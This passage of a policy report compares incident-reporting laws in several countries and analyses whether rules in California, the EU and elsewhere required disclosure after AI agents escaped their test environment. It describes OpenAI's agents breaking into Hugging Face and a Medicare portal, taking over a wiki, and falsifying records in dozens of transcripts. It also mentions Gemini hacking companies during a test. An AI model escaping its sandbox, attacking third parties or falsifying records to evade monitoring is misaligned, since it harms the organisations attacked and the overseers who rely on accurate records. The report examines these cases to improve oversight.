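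The regulations have produced very few incident reports. Inside Privacy's *Five major changes to the regulation of cybersecurity in the UK*, by lawyers at Covington, counts 13 in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021. The UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill impact assessment* attributes the low numbers to the narrow definition of a significant incident. Regulators had complained that the press was covering high-profile attacks when nobody had reported the crucial details to them.

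The invented hospital network shows how an AI compromise could go unreported. Its British hospitals kept appointments running by sorting letters by hand, so they could reasonably have concluded that the tampered model had not disrupted any service enough to require a report.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On 12 November 2025, the government introduced a Bill to widen these duties, and it passed its third reading in the Commons on 16 June 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. It is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords will return to the Bill on 7 December.

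The new deadlines will not start immediately when the Bill becomes an Act. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* lists incident reporting among the measures that need secondary legislation. Ministers plan to consult on the thresholds for a "significant" impact before the duty begins.

The Bill would introduce two reports, with the same time limits as the EU's NIS2 directive. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, an organisation would send its name, the affected service and brief details. Within 72 hours, it would send a second report describing the incident's timing, nature and likely impact, as far as it knew them, and state whether an incident at another regulated organisation was the cause. If several hospitals named the same supplier, officials could quickly see that this was one attack.

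Organisations would send both reports to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre at the same time. They would also have to report an intrusion likely to have a significant impact, even if it had not yet disrupted anything.

The Bill would extend to medium and large managed service providers, which run IT systems for other organisations and would report to the Information Commission. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, the Bill would also cover data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Data centres would report to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Their duty would be the broadest because it includes incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. In *Regulating data centres*, Gowling WLG interprets this as covering serious near misses.

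The Bill has no category for developing AI models. A developer that sells access to a hosted model might count as a cloud service provider, but one that only publishes weights probably would not. Regulators could also designate a company as a critical supplier. The government's main example is a firm that provided pathology services to the National Health Service. A cyberattack on it in 2024 led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. The provider of the hospitals' sorting model might qualify if enough hospitals depended on it, but further regulations would have to set its reporting duties.

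Under the new duty to warn customers, a data centre, digital service or managed service provider would have to identify and notify affected customers only after sending its full report, which could be three days after it discovered the incident. The government's factsheet gives no deadline in hours for the warning, so customers would still need one in their contracts.

Customers may also mistake a genuine warning for phishing, since both can ask them to change a password. In a survey of 1,000 British adults for Exclaimer, which sells email services, 46% had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. A provider can reduce this problem by agreeing with customers in advance how it will contact them in an emergency.

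### The British proposal on AI agents

On 12 October 2026, the government announced that it would explore strengthening the Bill against AI risks and look at how organisations could report near misses. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) adds that two government bodies were studying how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement had no timetable and placed no obligation on AI developers. She warned in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that any reporting duty might apply only to the victims.

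The Lords then added a clause about AI agents. It lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, according to Miller's *Cyber security*, a comment piece for the broadcaster LBC. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

Miller works for HelmGuard, which monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but his objection to the clause is good. HelmGuard's defences blocked one of its own agents when it tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. Reporting such an event would be voluntary because no incident followed.

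Polo's concern about victims also applies here. If British officials could question only the victim of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, they would not obtain the agents' instructions and reasoning.

### China

China's national reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one. Operators grade each incident as general, relatively major, major or particularly major, and must report all but the general ones. An incident is at least relatively major if it leaks more than a million people's personal information or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

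The deadline depends on who the operator is:

- Critical infrastructure operators have one hour to tell their sector regulator and the police. If the incident is major or worse, the regulator has another half hour to pass the report to national authorities.
- Central government departments and the bodies they manage have two hours.
- Everyone else has four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace authority.

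The first report should describe the system, the type of incident, the harm and the steps taken, but an operator that does not yet know the cause can add it later. Without this allowance, these limits would be very hard to meet. A final report is due within 30 days after the operator finishes dealing with the incident.

The measures also require operators to use contracts or similar means to oblige their security and maintenance contractors to tell them promptly about any incident and help them report it. A careful buyer would want such a term anyway. The requirement does not clearly extend to the developer of a downloaded model.

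The measures have no separate category for AI. A worm that stole a million customer records from an AI company would clearly be reportable. The theft of model weights is harder to grade, because the developer still has its own copy and may not be able to quantify its direct loss.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not create a duty to report AI incidents. The amendments may still affect reporting because they raise fines, which can reach 10 million yuan for the most serious breaches of security duties.

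An older Chinese rule does require reports specifically about AI. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services have had to stop generating any illegal content they discover, correct the model and inform the authorities. The duty concerns what a model produces, so it could apply to a backdoor that makes a chatbot produce banned material, but not to one that secretly transfers money to a thief.

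### India

In April 2022, CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, issued a rule requiring organisations to report 20 types of incident within six hours. The last type covers attacks and "malicious/suspicious activities" affecting systems, servers, software or applications "related to Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".

This wording covers attacks on AI systems. A poisoned model or stolen model weights fit it well, and nobody has to be injured, unlike under California's frontier AI law. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice because of poor training would not fit, since nobody attacked it. If an AI agent broke into a bank's ordinary payment system, the bank would have to report unauthorised access, but the AI category would add nothing to that duty.

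In practice, the duty is narrower than the list of incidents, which includes targeted scanning of critical networks, something large organisations experience constantly. In answers to common questions published in May 2022, CERT-In said the six-hour deadline applies to severe incidents, such as serious intrusions into public infrastructure, data leaks and threats to human safety. Organisations can send what they know within six hours and the rest within a reasonable period. CERT-In also says the rule applies to foreign companies that serve users in India.

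Eleven industry bodies, including the US Chamber of Commerce, asked India to give companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of six. They argued that six hours was too short and would distract companies while they were trying to understand and contain an attack. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior technology minister, replied that six hours was generous because countries such as Singapore were stricter. The comparison was only partly fair, because Singapore's two-hour limit applies to the owners of critical systems, while India's rule covers almost every company.

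India kept its six-hour reporting deadline, but China relaxed the one it had proposed. China's December 2023 draft would have given every operator one hour to report a relatively major incident, but the final measures kept that limit only for critical infrastructure.

### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia

South Korea comes closest to adding a reporting duty through its AI law. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations to assess risks, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Officials should learn from these results how a developer prepares for incidents, but the Act does not set a deadline for reporting a particular incident. The 24-hour cyber rule applies to intrusions, and the company must also send any new facts within 24 hours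 of confirming them.

Japan passed its law on infrastructure reporting in May 2025, and the duty must start by November 2026. The duty covers events that could lead to an intrusion, so it may capture some near misses. Japan's AI Promotion Act, also from 2025, lets the government investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the act has no fines and does not require them to report incidents.

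Singapore has no general AI law. The government's voluntary framework for generative AI recommends incident reporting, but the binding duty to report comes from the Cybersecurity Act. Amendments that took effect in October 2025 extended that duty to some incidents at suppliers whose systems connect to critical systems. A power company could therefore be required to report an attack on a contractor's AI service even if the attacker has not reached the company's own network.

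Australia requires critical infrastructure operators to report an incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects the availability of an essential service, and within 72 hours if the impact is smaller. Since May 2025, businesses with a turnover above 3 million Australian dollars have had to report ransom payments within 72 hours. The law limits how regulators can use those reports against the company that filed them. In December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead of creating a separate AI act.

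### Fast notices and fuller reports

A brief early notice is most useful when it contains something other organisations can search for, which in the LiteLLM attack was a version number. A regulator that received the number in the first few hours could have told companies to check their build machines and replace stolen credentials. A report sent only after a full analysis would have reached companies after the thieves had used many of those credentials.

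But early reports can be wrong. Grafana Labs at first believed it had replaced every exposed credential, so a report filed within six hours, without a follow-up, would have left a regulator with that mistaken account.

The slower design gives investigators time to find such errors. Under Japan's personal data law, a company must send a preliminary report within about three to five days and a final one within 30 days, or 60 if the breach may have been malicious. This timetable suits an investigation into poisoned training data, which can take weeks, but it is too slow for responding to a worm.

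A very short deadline is also harder for a small company to meet. A large bank has staff on duty at weekends, but a 30-person software firm may have nobody who can tell within an hour whether an incident is serious. The British plan to require three basic facts within 24 hours and a fuller report later seems a better general rule. Deadlines of an hour or two make more sense for power grid operators and others that already monitor their systems day and night.

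There is little evidence about which design prevents more harm. CERT-In recorded about 1.4 million incidents in both 2021 and 2022, so the six-hour rule did not cause an obvious jump in its first year. The total reached about 2 million in 2024. These figures include problems that CERT-In found itself and do not show how many companies reported on time. In South Korea, reports rose from 1,277 in 2023 to 1,887 in 2024, the year the 24-hour limit began, but attacks may also have increased.

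South Korea's largest mobile operator, SK Telecom, missed that limit when it found malware late on 18 April 2025 and reported it on the afternoon of 20 April. Investigators later concluded that attackers had taken SIM card data for about 27 million subscriber lines, and that the first malware dated from 2021. They also found that the company had discovered malware on some servers in February 2022 and never reported it. The maximum fine for late reporting was 30 million won, about $22,000, which gave a company of that size little financial reason to report.

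## Gaps between national regimes and ways to close them

A company with customers in several countries may have to report the same compromise by very different deadlines. A hypothetical hosting company in San Francisco runs AI models for customers in California, Germany, India and Britain. It has 300 employees, a European office in Germany and shares listed in New York. At 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, its engineers find a malicious update in the open-source software that runs the models.

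### One malicious update, four countries

The deadlines depend on how much the engineers know at that moment. In the first version of the story, they see at once that the malware has copied the email addresses and passwords of individual users and cut off most customers. In the second version, they see only the update at first. They find the theft in the logs at 15:00 on Tuesday, and the service never goes down. The times in the table are in San Francisco time.

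| Rule | What starts the clock | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's CERT-In rule | Noticing the incident | Monday 15:00 | Monday 15:00, if the update alone counts as severe |
| NIS2, early warning | Awareness of a significant incident | Tuesday 09:00 | Wednesday 15:00 |
| NIS2, fuller notice | Awareness of a significant incident | Thursday 09:00 | Friday 15:00 |
| EU and British data protection law | Awareness of a personal data breach | Thursday 09:00 | Friday 15:00 |
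| Britain's NIS Regulations | Awareness of an incident that disrupts the service | Thursday 09:00 | No report |
| SEC disclosure rule | Decision that the incident is material | 16 December, if the company decides on Thursday | 17 December, if it decides on Friday |
| California's breach law (notice to users) | Discovery of the breach | 6 January | 7 January |
| CIRCIA, if CISA's proposal were in force | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred | Thursday 09:00 | Friday 15:00 |
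| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | No report | No report |

The Indian report comes first, at 04:30 on Tuesday, Indian time. In the second version, the engineers have six hours to decide whether an update they barely understand is severe enough to report. The stock-market filing can come ten days later without breaking any rule, provided the company doesn't unreasonably delay its decision.

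In Germany, the host may have missed the deadline for its early warning. NIS2 also covers incidents that could cause severe disruption, so a regulator might argue that the host was aware of one on Monday morning, when it found malware on its servers. The early warning would then already have been six hours late when the logs revealed the theft 30 hours after that.

Small changes to the company or the attack also change who has to report:

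- If the host had 20 employees, NIS2 and Britain's NIS Regulations would probably not cover it. The Indian rule still would.
- If the host sold the infected software as a product, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would add another warning within 24 hours and another notice within 72.
- If the malware copied a customer's model weights instead of user data, the data protection and breach laws would no longer apply. A leading developer that had signed the EU's code of practice would have five days to report the theft after learning of it.
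- If the engineers caught the update on a test machine before it ran, the host would probably not have to tell anyone, although other users of the software would still be in danger.

The volunteers who maintain the software have no deadline in any of these cases. The host's customers have their own deadlines, but some start only when the host warns them. If a German bank hears about the theft on Wednesday, its time to report to its financial supervisor starts then, and no rule in the table gives the host a fixed number of hours to warn the bank.

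### Whether California's law covered the Hugging Face intrusion

The invented host has several deadlines to meet. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it was unclear whether OpenAI had any.

California decided that the intrusion did not have to be reported under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

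Arnold and Llerena (2026) reach a less certain answer in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They rule out the three categories of critical safety incident that require actual harm, which leaves the deception category. That category has three elements.

The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside review in August found that agents had falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, which makes this element easier to establish. But the examples were small, so OpenAI could still argue that they did not subvert its monitoring.

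Under SB 53, the deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena argue that a test of hacking on set tasks is not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

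Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because the intrusion injured nobody, cost relatively little and fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage the law describes. The best counterargument is that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The agents carried out such an attack on a smaller scale, and the law requires evidence of increased risk, not an actual catastrophe.

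California's conclusion is therefore defensible, but a cautious developer could reasonably have filed a report. Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that nobody can judge deception or catastrophic risk without the details a report is supposed to provide.

A report under SB 53 might not have provided these details anyway, since the form requires little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what pressures the task put on the models, how long detection took and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI voluntarily answered several of these questions in August.

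New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, and from the start of 2027 developers will have 72 hours to report one in either state. The same argument about whether an event qualifies could still recur. Fischer and Presta conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that none of this year's breakouts has clearly met the definition.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covered it

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before disclosing them publicly. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced it the next day. If first telling the Commission counts as a report, it came well within the five days the code of practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach.

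Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident, both because of the harm and because the main model was still in testing. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians concluded that OpenAI did have to report it, but that later incidents may not be reportable.

Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the intrusion because it caused none of the listed harms, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. They note that the Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. OpenAI would have found it awkward to rely on the narrower definition because it had signed the code. A developer that hadn't signed could do so more easily.

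On testing, the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts therefore consider it inapplicable to these incidents. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, also believe that it doesn't cover this phase, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

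The Commission disagrees. One of its officials said the Commission would not apply the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading is likely to lead to the first legal disputes.

The Commission's reading would at least give it some authority over incidents like this one. But a developer has to set up monitoring before a model escapes, and according to the official, the Act does not yet apply at that stage. The exemption also may not have covered every agent, because about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the unreleased model. If OpenAI had already put Sol on the European market, those agents would be harder to describe as pre-market research.

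### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first reports did not satisfy the Commission. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, convened the AI Office's scientific panel on 9 October, and the office asked both companies for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models.

The Commission sent more questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, so it was asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter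 #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Formally, the Commission has only asked for information, although several outlets, including Euronews in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), described its October requests as an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI this month or in January. The Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would be the first real test of its reading of the testing exemption.

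### Duties in other countries

Most other laws require the attacked company to report the incident. Hugging Face may have had to notify a European data protection authority within 72 hours if the search records the agents read included personal data and the breach posed a risk to people. India's six-hour rule may also have applied if the intrusion counted as severe. Britain's NIS Regulations would have required a report only if the attack significantly disrupted the service, and CIRCIA was not in force.

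None of these rules appears to have required OpenAI to report what its agents did in another company's systems. Criminal law is also difficult to apply. Fischer and Presta point out that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an AI system acted on its own.

### Six gaps and the available remedies

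The two cases show six gaps. Some of the remedies in the table are already in effect, though often only for companies that volunteer, and others are still proposals.

| Gap | Already in use | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Many AI laws require a report only after serious harm | The EU code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches, for companies that sign | A broader definition in SB 53 |
| The law may not reach unreleased models | California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | OpenAI's amendment to SB 53 |
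| Some upstream suppliers have no duty | The Cyber Resilience Act, for commercial software | Britain's power to designate critical suppliers |
| Near misses go unreported | Voluntary reports under NIS2, and internal tracking under the EU code | A British reporting route, and regular summaries to governments |
| Developers have no general duty to warn companies their agents attack | Voluntary warnings | Mandatory disclosure, and the Manchester Compact |
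| Governments seldom see one another's reports | The legal power in Article 78(5) of the AI Act | Agreements to use that power, and a common format for AI incidents |

### Amending SB 53

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. They would also base the duty to report on what a government could learn from an event, such as that a model has an unexpected ability in hacking or biology, or that the developer's security failed. They argue that because existing reports are so short, a wide range of events could qualify without burdening companies much.

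A word like "unexpected" gives developers little guidance, because researchers see models do unexpected things every day and two companies could interpret it very differently. To address this, Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the categories by regulation. The rules could then change as officials learn which events matter, but developers would have to follow a definition that could shift from year to year. Putting the clearest cases, such as the theft of model weights, in the law itself would help.

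OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor these models for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days before OpenAI's request, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

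This wording covers the Hugging Face intrusion and, because it includes the word "could", perhaps some failed attempts. It would not cover the agents' takeover of DseWiki, which anyone could edit, or a human thief copying a model's weights. A developer would still have to report such a theft only if somebody was hurt. A duty to monitor is useful to the state only if the developer must also report what it finds.

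Some critics see a commercial motive in OpenAI's request. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes would push costs onto smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Governor Gavin Newsom that young companies often cannot afford the cost of complying with regulation.

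The objection has some force, but much less if the new duties apply only to developers that SB 53 classes as "large". Even the smaller companies within the law's scope have trained models so large that few start-ups could afford to train them. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Fischer and Presta still described the definition as narrow on 30 November. Legislators will have other chances to change it, because SB 53 requires the state to revisit the law every year. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, his earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion.

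### Suppliers without duties

The hypothetical host found the malicious update itself. The software's maintainers may have known sooner, but as volunteers they had no duty to tell anyone. The seller of a poisoned dataset might also have no specific cybersecurity duty if the data contained no personal information and the general rules did not cover the seller's sector.

It seems better to place reporting duties on the companies that profit from software or distribute it on a large scale than on every supplier. Volunteers who maintain packages at weekends cannot realistically meet a 24-hour deadline. If the law required it, some would stop publishing their work, leaving their users with unmaintained software. Package registries can often see which version is malicious and remove it, so they are also well placed to send a warning.

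Britain's planned power to designate critical suppliers would cover some important companies, but regulators would have to identify them in advance. Few people outside software development would have named LiteLLM or Trivy as critical before March.

In the EU, a company that builds on another company's general-purpose model can already complain to the Commission if it suspects that the model's provider has broken the AI Act, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). This gives the company some leverage over a secretive provider, but only once it suspects a problem.

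### Near misses

The AI Act does not mention near misses. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the code of practice mentions them in three places. Companies that sign the code must consider near misses when they identify risks, reassess their safety frameworks and update their reports on particular models. They therefore have reason to keep internal records of near misses, but don't have to report each one to the AI Office.

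It would be impractical to require a separate report every time a filter stops an agent from doing something it shouldn't. A large developer might have to file thousands a week, and officials could easily miss the few that mattered. Arnold and Llerena favour regular reports for less urgent matters and would let companies combine and anonymise them. A quarterly summary could show how many times agents tried to leave their test environments, how far they got and which control stopped them.

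A duty to report only what a developer's own risk assessments find could discourage the developer from looking for problems, because it could reduce its workload by doing fewer or weaker assessments. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for the assessments. Officials should also treat a rise in reported near misses with caution, because it may only mean that a company has improved its monitoring.

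Near-miss reports could have been useful in July, because OpenAI had several warnings about its agents before they reached Hugging Face. A regulator that received a quarterly summary in July might still have read it too late, but other developers could have used an earlier warning to check their own test environments. Anthropic found its misconfigured tests only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look.

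### Warning companies in other countries

When OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta also describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google did not tell the public for nearly two months, until The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

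Reporting laws barely address such cases because they mostly require a company to notify its own regulator, customers or users. The Australian government was none of these for the agent's developer. A report to California or Brussels might not have reached it, and a foreign victim may not know which authority to ask.

A law could require a developer to warn any organisation its agents have broken into, wherever that organisation is, within a day or two of having good reason to suspect a break-in. The first message would only need to name the affected system, give the time of the attack and list any credentials to replace. If the developer can't find a suitable contact, it could send the warning to the national CSIRT, which should know how to reach the victim.

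Sharing preliminary findings can help other investigators, although companies may object that an early warning can be wrong and cause needless alarm. OpenAI waited to finish its investigation before it told Australia, but it has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In the Hugging Face case, an incomplete message was enough to connect the two companies' investigations.

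Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that a company send the government a simple notice while it is still containing the incident, and the details afterwards. Neither kind of warning has to be public. A developer could tell a hospital about a stolen password immediately, and publish its account of the incident once the hospital had changed the password.

### Protecting those who report

A company that admits its agent broke into someone else's computers may expect lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion voluntarily and now faces an investigation by California's attorney general and questions from the Commission. Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary reporting subjects companies that cooperate to more scrutiny than those that keep incidents secret. KQED observed in July that a developer with no disclosed incidents may still have had some.

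The code of practice states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which offers a little reassurance. act legal reports that the Commission takes the same position in connection with its reporting template. Hennis thinks this may help explain why a company would report an event below the legal threshold. CIRCIA would go further by preventing regulators from basing enforcement on a report's contents, but that protection must wait for CISA's final rule.

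A careless company could report an incident to avoid enforcement. A law can prevent this by protecting only the report itself. A regulator could not use the report as evidence against the company, but could still act on server logs or a victim's complaint. A company that reported late, or left out what it knew, should lose the protection.

Employees need protection too, because they may know about an incident their employer has decided not to report. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and the AI Office has a secure inbox where people with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions.

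Outsiders have fewer ways to report incidents. Help Net Security notes that the AI Office's public complaints tool requires a name and contact details, and doesn't accept complaints about the obligations of general-purpose model providers. A DseWiki moderator who thought OpenAI should have reported the agents' takeover could not have used it to complain. Opening the tool to such complaints would be a fairly small change, although the office, which has around 125 staff, would need people to read them.

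### Exchanging reports between governments

Even a good report may stay with the authority that first receives it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws, such as Illinois's, that restrict what officials can share from developers' assessments of their internal models. These assessments may contain the information most relevant to national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility.

Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that protects it. Arnold and Llerena argue that the United States and its close allies would benefit from such exchanges, because the AI Office will receive reports about American companies that American officials may otherwise never see. The EU and the United States do not yet appear to have an agreement on sharing AI incident reports.

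Companies may fear that sharing incident reports would expose their trade secrets, and a detailed report about a new way to attack AI systems would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The political obstacles may be greater. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so his administration may not want to help the EU collect more evidence about them. A first agreement could avoid some of these problems by covering only technical warning signs, such as file hashes, the version numbers of malicious releases and the addresses an attacker used.

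Shared reports are also easier to use if they have the same structure. In 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 economies, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). It sets out standard information items for reports on operational incidents, including cyberattacks. Financial authorities can adopt all or part of it.

With a similar format for AI, the invented host could enter the name of the infected software once and reuse the entry in its reports to Germany, India and Britain. Its analysts would have more time to investigate, and officials could directly compare reports from different countries. The format would need extra fields for models, datasets and agents because FIRE was designed for finance. None of the AI laws discussed here requires such a format.

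A common format would not change any deadline or determine which incidents must be reported. The Indian report would still be due at 15:00 on Monday, perhaps with most of its fields empty. Including everything any country might want could also make the first report slower to write, so that report should have few fields.

The European Commission says it wants its reporting rules for high-risk AI systems to align with the OECD's common framework. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that companies will adopt a shared approach if it costs less than preparing separate paperwork for each country. This seems likely in countries that import most of their AI. Christoph expects more resistance from governments that want to build up their own AI industries and may prefer domestic rules, even if they cost more.

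### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. It has four aims: people should keep control of AI, developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* does not define an incident or specify how many hours developers have to report one.

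Britain wants the G20 countries to sign the compact at their summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Unlike the eight countries behind the joint supply-chain guidance, the G20 includes China, India and the EU as well as the United States, so a G20 agreement could cover most leading developers and many of the organisations their agents might attack.

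Agreement will be difficult. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The EU hopes that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make a global agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, but Congress cannot sign an agreement for the president. Governments that do sign may agree only on principles, which would leave each country's thresholds and deadlines unchanged.

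The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham has acknowledged the world can't wait until the summit. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards define a reportable incident and set a time limit for warning victims abroad, developers could start following them in 2027 without waiting for a treaty or new law.
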